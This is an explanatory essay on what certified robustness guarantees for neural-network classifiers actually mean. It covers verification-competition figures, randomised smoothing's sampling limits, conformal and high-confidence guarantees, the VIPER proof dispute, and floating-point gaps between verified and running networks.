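Papers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a verifier also proves that the label is constant within the radius. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives recent values from a yearly contest between verifiers. The organisers' benchmark includes six networks with certified training, each checked on 10,000 test images. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten categories, and TinyImageNet has somewhat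 larger ones in 200.

| Images and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
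| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

A timeout means the verifier reached no answer within 1,000 seconds, and such images do not count as certified. The share of images on which the first network is both correct and robust therefore lies between 66.04% and 72.62%. For the wide network in the second row, it lies between 60.28% and 74.61%. The wide network could be the more robust of the two, even though a smaller share of its images was certified.

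The share of images with certificates is a lower limit on the share that are robust, and attacks provide an upper limit. A successful attack proves that an image is not robust, so the robust share can be no larger than the share that survives every attack tried. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports both figures for its networks, using a standard collection of attacks called AutoAttack. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, 68.39% of images survived the attacks and 65.08% had certificates. At 8/255 the figures were 36.69% and 35.84%, which leaves less than 1% of images in doubt.

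For networks without certified training, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be very far apart. Melis and colleagues also trained a network on attacked images only. At 2/255 it labelled 88.67% of unaltered images correctly and 72.41% correctly under attack, both higher than their certified network. But the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, and they list the network's certified accuracy as roughly zero. Ten images are too few to show that. If the verifier could certify 26% of all images, it would still fail on ten in a row about 5% of the time. The missing certificates also do not mean that the network is easy to fool, since it may only be hard to analyse.

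Certified accuracy is measured on a fixed set of test images, but Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) point out in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that standard statistics can extend the result to new images. If a network has a certified accuracy of 66.04% on 10,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on sampling error, gives 95% confidence that its certified accuracy on new images is at least 64.8%. This inference requires that the new images come from the same source as the test images and that nobody used the test images to choose the network.

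Researchers in this field often break the second requirement. Kaulen and colleagues say it seems common to adjust a method's settings on the test set. They call this "clearly problematic", but did it in their main experiments so that their results could be compared with earlier ones. They then repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with settings chosen on a separate fifth of the training images. The results were worse every time, and they conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. Part of the drop may have come from having fewer images to train on, but a published certified accuracy is still probably a little higher than the model would achieve on new data.

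They also found that progress at larger radii has been marginal since researchers first trained networks with interval bounds. The comparison by Melis and colleagues is consistent with this. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, plain interval training reaches 35.28% certified accuracy and Melis and colleagues' new method reaches 35.84%. The best figure, 40.39%, comes from SortNet, a network designed so that its output can never change faster than its input. At 2/255, however, SortNet is about eight points behind Melis and colleagues' method. A paper can therefore claim the best certified accuracy at one radius with a method that does badly at another.

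### Constant but wrong

A certificate shows that the label stays the same for every input within a given radius of the original, but that label may be wrong for the original or for the altered inputs. Certified accuracy addresses the first problem by counting only images whose original version the model labels correctly. The second problem remains if a change within the radius can turn the image into a picture of something else.

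Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that a classifier can give wrong answers within its certified radius. They took a classifier of handwritten digits with a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. This radius lets each pixel's brightness change by up to 102 levels out of 255, enough to fade a white stroke to light grey and brighten the black background to dark grey. Starting from 100 test images, they looked for changes within the radius that would make people read a different digit. A program succeeded on 37% of the images, and people working by hand succeeded on 88%. The classifier agreed with human readers on 60% of the program's images and only 12% of the handmade ones. Its certificates were all valid, but they guaranteed only that its answer would stay the same, so it still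 answered "3" when the image had been changed into a 5.

The experiment used very simple images, handwritten digits, and a radius about fifty times as large as 2/255. Tramèr and colleagues chose digits because no other image task had classifiers that were robust at such radii. The result is a reason not to assume that a larger certified radius is always better. It does not cast doubt on the CIFAR-10 figures, because it would be very hard to turn a photograph of a cat into one of a dog at 2/255.

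A better measure of distance would only partly help. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that always agrees with human judgement is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Anyone who had such a distance could correctly classify any new picture by copying the label of the nearest labelled one.

### Inputs that arrive already altered

On a test set, the verifier checks the region around a clean image. In use, it can only check the region around whatever input the system receives. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) stress in *Et Tu Certifications* that an input an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate.

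Suppose a classifier takes a single number as input and answers A below 0.5 and B above, and a verifier checks every point within 0.04 of the input it receives. An attacker takes an input at 0.45, where A is correct, and moves it to 0.55. The verifier checks everything from 0.51 to 0.59, finds that the classifier answers B throughout, and issues a certificate for the wrong answer.

That attacker moved the input by 0.1, more than the radius. An attacker limited to 0.04 cannot turn an A into a certified B. The input would have to start just below 0.5 and end below 0.54, which is within 0.04 of the boundary, so the verifier would not issue a certificate. Mangal and colleagues prove this in general. If the attacker moved the input by no more than ε, the original lies within ε of the input received. If the received input also has a certificate at ε, the model gives both inputs the same label,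 so the attack has failed.

Under one robustness theorem as stated, an input "is not an adversarial example" if the model's answer comes with a certificate. This leaves out the limit on the attacker, which appears only in the proof and the surrounding text. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. If the model mislabelled the original input, it gives the altered version the same wrong label.

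The region to check also depends on what the attacker can do. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who can insert words into a text. The original is then the received text with those words removed, so the verifier has to consider deletions. With the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms, the direction doesn't matter because the distance from the original to the altered input is the same as the distance back.

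### Changes of another kind

Many harmless changes to a picture are very large in ℓ∞. If the camera shifts by one pixel, every pixel along the edge of a white line on a black road can jump from 0 to 255, but the certificate allows a jump of only 2. Cullen and colleagues note that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts. The same goes for stickers on a stop sign, which change a small part of the picture by a large amount.

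A certificate in one norm also gives only a weak guarantee in another. Cullen and colleagues give the conversion, under which an ℓ2 certificate of radius 0.5 for a picture with 3,072 numbers guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 in one abstract and an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 in another are therefore almost the same guarantee against an attacker who changes every number slightly, even though the first looks far stronger.

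Mangal and colleagues reply that the same mathematics can handle other changes. A researcher can describe a rotation by its angle and limit that angle instead of limiting each pixel. This works in principle, but the limits can be tiny. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark for a camera moving in a room, with example limits of a hundredth of a millimetre for movement and 0.00025 degrees for rotation. Vibration alone would push a robot's camera past both. A paper could truthfully call a model certified within these limits "certified against camera motion", so readers should check how large the limits are.

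### Do certificates make a model secure?

In a paper subtitled "Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security", Cullen and colleagues argue that a certificate cannot show whether anyone has tampered with the input, because both right and wrong labels can be certified. Their example is a classifier that ignores its input and always predicts the same class, with an expected score of 0.75. Every input gets a certificate, but the certificates are useless.

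The example shows a problem with bare certificates, but not with certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, where the ten categories are equally common in the test set, this classifier would have a certified accuracy of 10%, which is clearly poor. Once the model is in use, however, nobody has the correct labels needed to measure certified accuracy. A certificate displayed next to a live prediction is therefore a bare certificate and has the same problem.

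They also worry that the word "guarantee" gives users a false sense of security, which could lead a company with a certified model to neglect its other defences. This is plausible, but they argue for it without measuring it, and they call for research on how users understand these terms. The experiment on automated financial advisers suggests that the danger may be smaller for the general public than they fear, but it is weak evidence about engineers who decide which defences to pay for.

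Mangal and colleagues, writing two years earlier, give two main arguments for certification. The first is that a model must at least be robust to small norm-bounded changes. If it changes its answer when no pixel value has changed by more than two steps, it is unlikely to withstand an attacker with more freedom. The second is that certificates end the cycle of attack and defence.

The first argument supports further research, but it also supports the point in the subtitle, since meeting a minimum requirement does not make a system secure. The requirement is also not a minimum for every system. Someone who puts stickers on a road sign cannot adjust each pixel in the car's camera, so a model could fail the ℓ∞ test and still read the sign correctly. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge the complaint that the usual threat model gives attackers too little freedom in one way and too much in another.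 Current networks also do not meet the requirement. The first network in the table has no certificate for about a third of the CIFAR-10 test images when each colour value can change by up to two steps.

The argument about ending the cycle holds up better. Mangal and colleagues prove that a model's accuracy under any attack within the radius is at least its certified accuracy, provided no change within the radius alters the true label. The digits with a radius of 0.4 break this condition. A better attack could lower the AutoAttack figure of 68.39%, but not the certified figure of 65.08% for the same network and images, barring rounding errors and faults in the verifier. Cullen and colleagues accept that the label stays constant if the attacker is known to keep within the radius, but deny that real attackers can be relied on to do so. Certificates do not stop the cycle from continuing with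 rotations, stickers or larger changes.

They go too far, though, when they argue that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable and actionable information a certificate technique currently offers. A certificate is useful to an operator who has good reason to believe that attackers are limited, because it rules out a successful attack. The absence of a certificate is also less reliable than they suggest. The tiny network with a constant margin of 0.1 gets no certificate at radius 0.1, and neither did the first ten images for the network that survived 72% of attacks.

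Certifying live inputs can also take too long. A car, for example, cannot wait 1,000 seconds for a verifier. Mangal and colleagues recommend networks with a known Lipschitz constant, which is a limit K on how fast the scores can change as the input changes. With a suitable K, a margin of Δ guarantees a constant label within a radius of Δ/K, and this radius takes almost no time to compute. The system can then refuse to answer when the radius is too small, but an attacker can keep sending inputs that fail the check until the system is of little use.

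They also argue that accuracy, robustness and easy certification are compatible in theory. If inputs with different labels are always at least 2ε apart, some function is perfectly accurate, robust at ε and easy to certify. They add that such a function may not be easy, or even practical, to learn. Summarizing this as "there is no trade-off" would omit that qualification, and the networks in the table show a large trade-off in practice.

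Even careful researchers slip into the broader wording. In a closing statement on ethics, Kaulen and colleagues write that certified training is used "to obtain provably safe neural networks", and that they therefore expect no negative ethical implications. Two sentences later they caution that their results may not carry over to other data or threat models. Someone can prove that such a network labels about two-thirds of a set of small test photographs correctly, and still does so when no colour value changes by more than two steps out of 255. An accurate description, "certified at 2/255 on 66% of CIFAR-10 test images", is short enough for an abstract.

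## What the probability in a guarantee refers to

The certificates that verifiers issued for the CIFAR-10 networks hold with certainty, barring software faults. Many other guarantees allow for a chance of failure, such as 0.1%, and readers need to know what is random to interpret that figure. If the random part is noise that a program draws while checking an image, any given image has at most a 0.1% chance of getting a false certificate, and a second run with fresh noise would probably expose the mistake. If the random part is instead the choice of image, the guarantee may fail on the same 0.1% of images every time, and an attacker who finds one can keep using it.

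### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the theorem behind most work on this method. It starts with an ordinary classifier f, the base classifier, and uses it to define a second one, g, the smoothed classifier. For any image, g's answer is the label f would give most often across endless copies of the image, each with random noise added to every colour value. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With σ = 0.25, it typically shifts each colour value by about 64 levels out of 255, far more than the attacks the method protects against.

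Suppose f answers "cat" for a share p of the noisy copies. An attacker who moves the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of copies by r, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily if r is small compared with σ. Cohen and colleagues worked out which base classifier would lose the most "cat" answers from such a move. It is one with a flat boundary at right angles to the move, and its share of "cat" falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve number is below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. "Cat" keeps its majority while this share is above one half, which is true for every r smaller than

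> R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

"Works with any classifier" describes the theorem better than the method. The theorem assumes nothing about f, but in practice an ordinary network does badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy ones. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) points out that the need for such training prevents people from directly certifying off-the-shelf models.

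Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so a program estimates it. The program labels 100 noisy copies to guess the most common answer, then labels n fresh copies, usually 100,000, and counts how many agree with the guess. From this count it computes a lower confidence bound on p, a number that exceeds the true p with probability at most α, usually 0.001. The program abstains if the bound is one half or less, and otherwise uses the bound in place of p in the formula.

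A paper can state clearly what is random in a phrase short enough for an abstract. Cohen and colleagues write that their guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − α "over the randomness in CERTIFY", which is their program. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which applies smoothing to perceptual hashes (image fingerprints that should survive small edits), uses the phrase "over the certification samples".

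The 99.9% refers to how often the program is right over many runs. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, notes that confidence intervals guarantee nothing about an individual estimate once it has been made. After the program has printed a radius, g either gives the same answer everywhere within it or doesn't.

### A ceiling on the radius

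Even if f gives the same answer for every noisy copy, the program cannot conclude that p is 1. If p were below 0.99993, then 100,000 copies in a row would agree less than 0.1% of the time, so 0.99993 is the bound. In general, the bound after n matching answers is α^(1/n). This puts a ceiling on the radius, which rises very slowly with n:

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on p | Largest radius at σ = 0.25, α = 0.001 |
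|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 1.09 |

If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the bound is about 0.989 and the radius falls to 0.57. An attacker limited to an ℓ2 radius of 1 can change 100 colour values by 25 levels each, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each.

The ceiling explains why certified accuracy often drops abruptly to zero in published results. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues report that a classifier with σ = 0.5 has a certified accuracy of 29% at radius 1.5 and zero at radius 2. The drop occurs because no image can get a radius above 1.91 with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, not because the network suddenly becomes fragile. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) call these drops "certified accuracy waterfalls".

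Readers can also use the ceiling to check a paper's figures. A summary table near the start of Cohen and colleagues' paper lists a certified accuracy of 19% at radius 2 for σ = 0.5, with 57% accuracy on unaltered images. That is impossible, because radius 2 is above the ceiling for σ = 0.5. The detailed results in the appendix show that the 19% belongs to σ = 1, where accuracy on unaltered images is only 44%. It looks like a copying slip, but it understates how much accuracy on unaltered images was lost to get robustness at that radius.

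Some researchers tried to get past the ceiling by using more noise for some images than for others. Súkeník and colleagues argue that most of this work lacked a valid proof, because the original theorem requires the same σ at the original image and at every altered version. Those certificates were therefore unjustified, which is worse than an overclaim. The correct theorem they derive is restrictive. For a CIFAR-10 image with p = 0.999, a certificate of radius 1 requires at least that σ stay at or above 95.3% of its value at the original image throughout that radius.

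A small radius is weak evidence that an image is easy to attack, because the formula uses only p and takes the worst case for everything else. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) shows for a related kind of noise that certificates can fall far below the true robustness where the boundary between labels curves sharply, and that the gap grows with the number of values in the input.

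### The smoothed classifier and the program that imitates it

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g. The base classifier f may be as easy to fool as before, so "we certified our network" is wrong if the network is f. Cullen and colleagues are careful to say that the method recasts the model as a smoothed classifier and certifies that classifier.

Nobody can run g either, because it is defined by infinitely many noisy copies. Instead, a prediction program labels a limited number of copies and returns the most common label, or abstains if the counts for the top two labels are too close. With probability at least 1 − α, it either abstains or gives g's answer. Someone who relies on a certificate for the original image and a prediction for the altered one depends on two random procedures, so the chance that at least one goes wrong is up to 2α, or 0.2%.

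On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' prediction program abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 noisy copies of each, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Most abstentions with 100 copies were on images that g misclassifies, so accuracy was still 65%, compared with 69% with 10,000.

An attacker can make the program abstain most of the time with an alteration slightly smaller than the certified radius, which can leave the correct label barely ahead of its rival. The certificate remains true because g's answer has not changed, but the user does not receive it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the correct label keeps a clear lead.

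### One input or the whole test set

Cohen and colleagues' abstract reports a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet against ℓ2 changes smaller than 0.5. The body of the paper calls such figures "approximate", because α, the maximum chance of a false certificate, applies to each image separately. They certified 500 images with α = 0.001, so the expected number of false certificates is at most 0.5, and the chance of at least one is up to 39%. For all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, the expected number would be up to 50.

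The paper explains this and derives a correction in an appendix. For 500 images, the correction turns 49% into a lower bound of about 48%, with 99.9% confidence. The paper calls the difference negligible and reports the uncorrected figures. This is reasonable, and the paper discloses it by using the word "approximate" everywhere except in the abstract.

A researcher who wants all 500 certificates to be true at once, with 99.9% confidence, can set α to 0.001/500 = 0.000002 for each. At σ = 0.25, this lowers the ceiling on the radius only from 0.95 to 0.91. Certifying a larger radius, by contrast, requires many more samples in this method.

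The choice of images matters more than α here. A share of 49% measured on 500 images has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points when used to estimate the share among similar images, and neither α nor the correction in the appendix accounts for it.

### Saving on samples

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds of computing time per ImageNet image. Voráček observes that much of this computation is wasted, since ten copies may be enough to show that an image will not get the desired radius. But if a program keeps checking the count and stops once the result is favorable, the total chance of a false certificate rises above α, because each check is another chance for a lucky streak.

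His remedy is to divide α among the checks. The program checks after 2, 4, 8, 16 copies and so on, and allows an error probability of α/2 at the first check, α/6 at the second, and α/(k(k + 1)) at the k-th. These probabilities add up to at most α however long the program runs. The guarantee keeps its original meaning because the noise is still the only random part.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction changes what is random. It returns a set of labels that should contain the right one, rather than a single label. Suppose a hospital wants sets of possible diagnoses that include the true diagnosis 90% of the time. It takes 999 past cases that the model never trained on and scores each by how badly the model's prediction fits the true diagnosis. It then finds the 900th smallest score. For a new patient, the set contains every diagnosis whose score is no higher than that.

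If the new case comes from the same source as the 999 old ones, the score of its true diagnosis is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. This is true for any model, but a poor one produces larger sets.

The 90% is an average over patients. Suppose one group makes up nine tenths of the patients, and the sets contain the right diagnosis for 95% of that group and 45% of everyone else. The average is then 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. A paper can truthfully report "guaranteed 90% coverage" even though the sets miss the right diagnosis for most patients in the smaller group, which would badly mislead a doctor treating one of them. The hospital can get a 90% guarantee for each group by calibrating the groups separately, provided it has enough cases. With fewer than nine past cases in a group, the method has to include every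 possible diagnosis to guarantee 90%.

The 90% is also an average over the sets of past cases that the hospital could have drawn for calibration. The hospital calibrates only once, so the true coverage of its finished system may be higher or lower. With 99 cases instead of 999, it typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points in either direction.

Two recent methods use this approach to make smoothing faster. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* replaces the slow certificate with a quick check, which it calibrates against that certificate on a few hundred images. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, the number of noisy copies per image falls from 2,000 to 51. The quick check approves 56% of images, while the slow method certifies 70%. The guarantee is that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs will be approved even though an attacker has changed their label. In one test the measured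 rate was 5.79%, which does not contradict the theorem, because the 5% is also an average over calibration sets. The paper's subtitle includes the technical term for such averaged guarantees, "marginal guarantees", and the text states that the risk can exceed 5% in rare classes.

*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to predict p from a single pass over the image, then subtracts a margin calibrated on held-out images. The abstract offers "provably conservative certified radii" without giving a probability. The main comparison allows a 25% chance of failure. It applies the same level to the older methods, so the comparison is fair, and an appendix covers stricter levels down to 1%. But readers used to smoothing papers with α = 0.001 will expect a much stronger guarantee from the abstract.

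The abstract also states that whenever the calculated radius is positive, the second network's prediction provably matches the smoothed classifier's. But the theorem only limits failures to 25% of all inputs, and those failures could all be on inputs with a positive radius. If half of all inputs get a positive radius, up to half of those certificates could be false.

Figures from the other paper suggest that such a concentration can happen. In a test on news articles, where an attacker could insert up to five words or word fragments, the quick check approved only 4.5% of the articles, and the measured risk was 3.3% of all articles. That risk is below the 5% limit but equals almost three quarters of the approvals. The risk figure seems to count every approval that the slow certificate would have refused, so some of those articles may be robust. Still, the theorem does not limit how often approvals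 are wrong, which is what a user who sees an approval wants to know.

### High-confidence learning

In high-confidence learning, the random part is the training data. A 2019 paper by Philip Thomas and others calls such algorithms "Seldonian", after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The designer chooses a measure of harm, a limit on it and a small probability δ. The algorithm may return a system or report that it has found no solution, and it must satisfy

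> Pr(it returns a system whose expected harm is above the limit) ≤ δ.

In a hypothetical example, a program recommends insulin doses. The harm is the share of patients whose blood sugar falls dangerously low, the limit is 10%, and δ is 0.05. The algorithm uses part of the data to choose a dosing rule and keeps 2,000 patients back for a safety test. The example assumes for now that these patients were treated under the new rule. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true rate of harm is at most the observed rate plus 2.7 percentage points, with 95% confidence. A rule with an observed rate of 7% passes because its upper bound, 9.7%, is under the limit. At 8%, the upper bound is 10.7%, so the algorithm reports that it found no solution.

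If 1,000 hospitals ran this algorithm on their own data, on average at most 50 would adopt a rule that exceeds the limit. More than 5% of the adopted rules can still be unsafe, because the 1,000 includes hospitals that get no solution. Suppose every candidate rule exceeds the limit. Then 950 or more hospitals would typically get no solution, and every rule that the others adopted would be unsafe. "The returned policy is safe with 95% probability" is therefore an overclaim, although it looks like a restatement of the theorem. The limit also applies to an average over patients, so a rule can meet it while often harming one small group.

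The guarantee covers one use of the safety test. If a team tests ten unsafe rules on the same 2,000 patients and adopts whichever passes, the chance of adopting an unsafe rule can be as high as 50%. Researchers who tune certified networks on the test set have a similar problem. A paper should state how many candidates reached the final test.

The hospital's records usually come from patients treated under an old rule. To estimate the harm of a new rule, the algorithm gives more weight to patients who received the treatment the new rule favours. If doctors gave the high dose at random to 10% of patients and the new rule would give it to 50%, each high-dose patient counts five times. This makes the Hoeffding margin five times as wide, nearly 14 percentage points, and the hospital would need 50,000 patients to bring it back to 2.7. With ten such decisions in a row, a single patient's weight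 could reach 5¹⁰, or almost ten million. If no doctor ever gave the high dose, the records contain no evidence about it.

Many algorithms avoid such wide margins by using approximate confidence bounds, for instance by treating an average as if it followed a bell curve. Thomas and others call these algorithms "quasi-Seldonian", so readers can tell that the probability is itself approximate.

Conformal prediction and high-confidence learning assume that future cases come from the same source as past ones. Smoothing certificates don't need this assumption, since they concern one given input, but the two faster versions do. The assumption can fail if an attacker can choose which inputs to send, not just alter them slightly, or if a hospital collects data on adults and later treats children. Park and colleagues say that a change in the inputs may require monitoring or recalibration. The hospital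 could repeat its safety test on recent patients, as long as it divides δ among the tests.

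## The gap between the verified model and the running program

Every certificate described so far applies to a mathematical network. A car runs a program on a chip, and the guarantee carries over only if that program behaves like the mathematical network. Computer scientists were arguing about this step from mathematics to running programs long before anyone verified a neural network.

### A microprocessor sold as proved correct

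In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* that a proof can settle how an abstract machine behaves, but not how a physical one will. The test case soon became VIPER, a microprocessor designed at a British Ministry of Defence research station for systems whose failure could kill people. In 1987 two of its designers wrote that they had proved mathematically that the gate-level design meets the top-level specification. An advertisement the following year offered "a proof that the chip conforms to it". Within about a year, a claim about a design had become a claim about a physical chip. MacKenzie (1991) wrote in *The fangs of the VIPER* that the resulting controversy revealed a fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means.

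NASA commissioned a review from a company specialising in formal methods. Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, found that even the claim about the design was too strong. The designers had described VIPER at four levels of detail: what each instruction does, the phases of its execution, the blocks of circuitry, and the logic gates. To prove that the gates carry out the instructions as specified, they needed to prove that each level correctly implements the one before it.

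| Link | What people did | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to phases | A machine-checked proof | Any formal link from the phases to the circuits |
| Instructions to blocks | A symbolic calculation of what the blocks compute for every instruction | A proof that these results match the specification |
| Blocks to gates | Simulation with more than 6,000 test patterns | A proof that the patterns cover every case, and a proof for the complete arithmetic unit |

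Avra Cohn of Cambridge University invalidated an earlier hand proof of the first link when she redid the work with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step. She found that the description of the phases was wrong. For example, it tested whether the previous instruction was legal, not the one the processor had just fetched. These errors never reached the chips, because the designers had written that description only for the proof. Cohn's own proof took six months and over a million elementary steps.

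The specification also did not cover resets or a memory that fails to respond in time, although halting in such cases was one of VIPER's safety features. According to the informal description, the processor would stop if a sum of signed numbers was too large to store, but the formal one left out signed numbers entirely.

Brock and Hunt concluded that VIPER "has not been formally verified", though engineers had simulated it extensively and checked it informally. They were not neutral, since their company had its own verified processor and they compare VIPER unfavourably with it throughout. But Cohn, who did much of the proof work, had reached a similar conclusion two years earlier. John Kershaw, who led the VIPER project, agreed in a foreword to the review that the proof was incomplete, but said he was still confident in the design because of careful informal argument, simulation and tests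 of actual chips. He also accepted Fetzer's point that nobody can strictly claim a "proof" of a physical device.

These two criticisms need different remedies. Brock and Hunt list the work that would complete the proof. No amount of work would answer Fetzer's objection, but changing "the chip" to "the design" in the claim would.

### Real numbers and floating point

Most verifiers of neural networks reason about exact real numbers. Deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. Szász and colleagues give a short example of the difference:

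> 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0 in single precision, and 1 in double precision.

Single precision keeps 24 binary digits. It can store 2²⁴, which is 16,777,216, but the next number it can store is 16,777,218. Adding 1 to 2²⁴ therefore has no effect, and single precision gives 0 for 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. Double precision keeps 53 binary digits and gives the correct answer, 1. Single precision also gives 1 if the calculation is reordered as 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, because the large numbers cancel before the 1 is added.

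A neural network mostly computes long sums. Graphics processors split these sums among many units working in parallel, and the order of addition can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed together. The order can even vary between two runs on the same machine, so one file of weights corresponds to many slightly different programs.

In an early demonstration published in 2021, Jia and Rinard showed that a verifier can approve a network that then misclassifies a nearby input because of rounding. According to Szász and colleagues, Jia and Rinard's attack works only when the verifier and the deployed network use different precisions. Zombori and others published a different attack the same year, which exploits rounding errors inside the verifier's solver. There the verifier's result is wrong even for the mathematical network, whereas Szász and colleagues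 were concerned with results that can be right for the mathematical network and still mislead people about the program.

They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the exact network, and practically sound if they hold for every output that the deployed program can produce. Theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness, even for a verifier that handles its own rounding carefully. Such a verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In single precision, it computes these bounds for the two sums above:

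| Order of addition | Verifier's bounds | Exact answer | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ | [0, 2] | 1 | 0 |
| 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 | [1, 1] | 1 | 1 |

Both sets of bounds contain the exact answer. But if the verifier adds in the second order and the deployed program in the first, the program returns 0, which is outside the verifier's bounds of [1, 1]. Szász and colleagues prove that this can happen under any fixed rounding rule if the program may add in any order. They also prove that if the program always adds in one known order, a verifier that follows the same order with the same precision gives bounds that hold for the program.

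To show that the problem is exploitable, they altered a classifier of handwritten digits so that its behaviour depended on where it ran. One version was 98.11% accurate in double precision and 0.11% accurate in single precision. Another version's accuracy depended on the order in which numbers were added. On a graphics processor with the PyTorch library, it was 0.11% accurate on images processed one at a time and 98.11% accurate on batches of ten.

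Szász and colleagues ran eight well-known verifiers, some in several configurations, on the first 100 test images. Every verifier missed the hidden behaviour in the network that responds to floating-point precision and in the hardest of the three networks that respond to the order of operations. All of them detected it in the easiest of those three. About half detected it in the middle one, which the researchers attribute to luck.

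The result for the hardest network matters mainly in principle. The network never misbehaved in any of the eight environments tested, and its exact mathematical version behaves normally, so "robust" was correct for the property these verifiers check. Szász and colleagues reply that nobody can list every order that a complex system might use, so a verifier should allow for all of them. The precision result matters more in practice, because people often run a downloaded network at a different precision from the one its makers used.

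### Ordinary networks and altered ones

Most robustness papers assume an attacker who can only change the input, not one who can alter the network in this way. Readers will also want to know whether rounding undermines certificates for untampered networks.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on an unusually careful certifier by Tobler and others. The certifier uses a limit on how fast the network's scores can change, computes in exact fractions so it makes no rounding errors of its own, and has a formal proof that its code is correct. But Tobler and others point out that the proof assumes the network also computes exactly.

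Murray first looked for any false certificates and found 30 for each of three networks in single precision, at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. These radii are less than a thousandth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file, which is about 0.004. In half precision, a coarser format that saves memory, the radii rose to as much as 0.009.

Murray then tested the radii that people actually report, using only images that an ordinary file can store. For each certified test image, a program searched within the radius for another image that the running network labels differently. Murray repeated the search on versions of the networks with deliberately altered weights.

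| Images | ℓ2 radius | False certificates found, ordinary network | False certificates found, altered network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 0 | 24 (0.25%) |
| Clothing | 0.25 | 0 | 204 (2.5%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 0 | 370 (7.9%) |

The percentages are shares of the certificates issued. The search can miss false certificates, so every figure in the last two columns is a minimum. Still, the zeros are reassuring, because most test images passed the check by a wide margin and the rounding errors in these networks are tiny. Murray objects that the certifier never checks the size of those errors. The altered digit network is almost as accurate as the original (98.33% against 98.40%), and the certifier cannot distinguish between them.

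Randomised smoothing can also certify false radii when it runs in floating-point arithmetic. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) built a simple classifier for which the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 around a point, although the smoothed classifier gives a different answer at a distance of about 0.8. They also proved that, for a two-class version of CIFAR-10, there is a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 3 on 1,000 test images, even though each of those images has an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

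The smoothing theorem relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of two similar images, which prevents a classifier from telling them apart reliably. Floating-point rounding can undermine this protection because it leaves traces of each original number in the last digits of the noisy one. Each trace is weak, but an image has thousands of numbers, and together their traces can reveal which image the noise was added to. The stated 0.1% failure probability covers only unlucky draws of noise, so taking more samples does not fix this.

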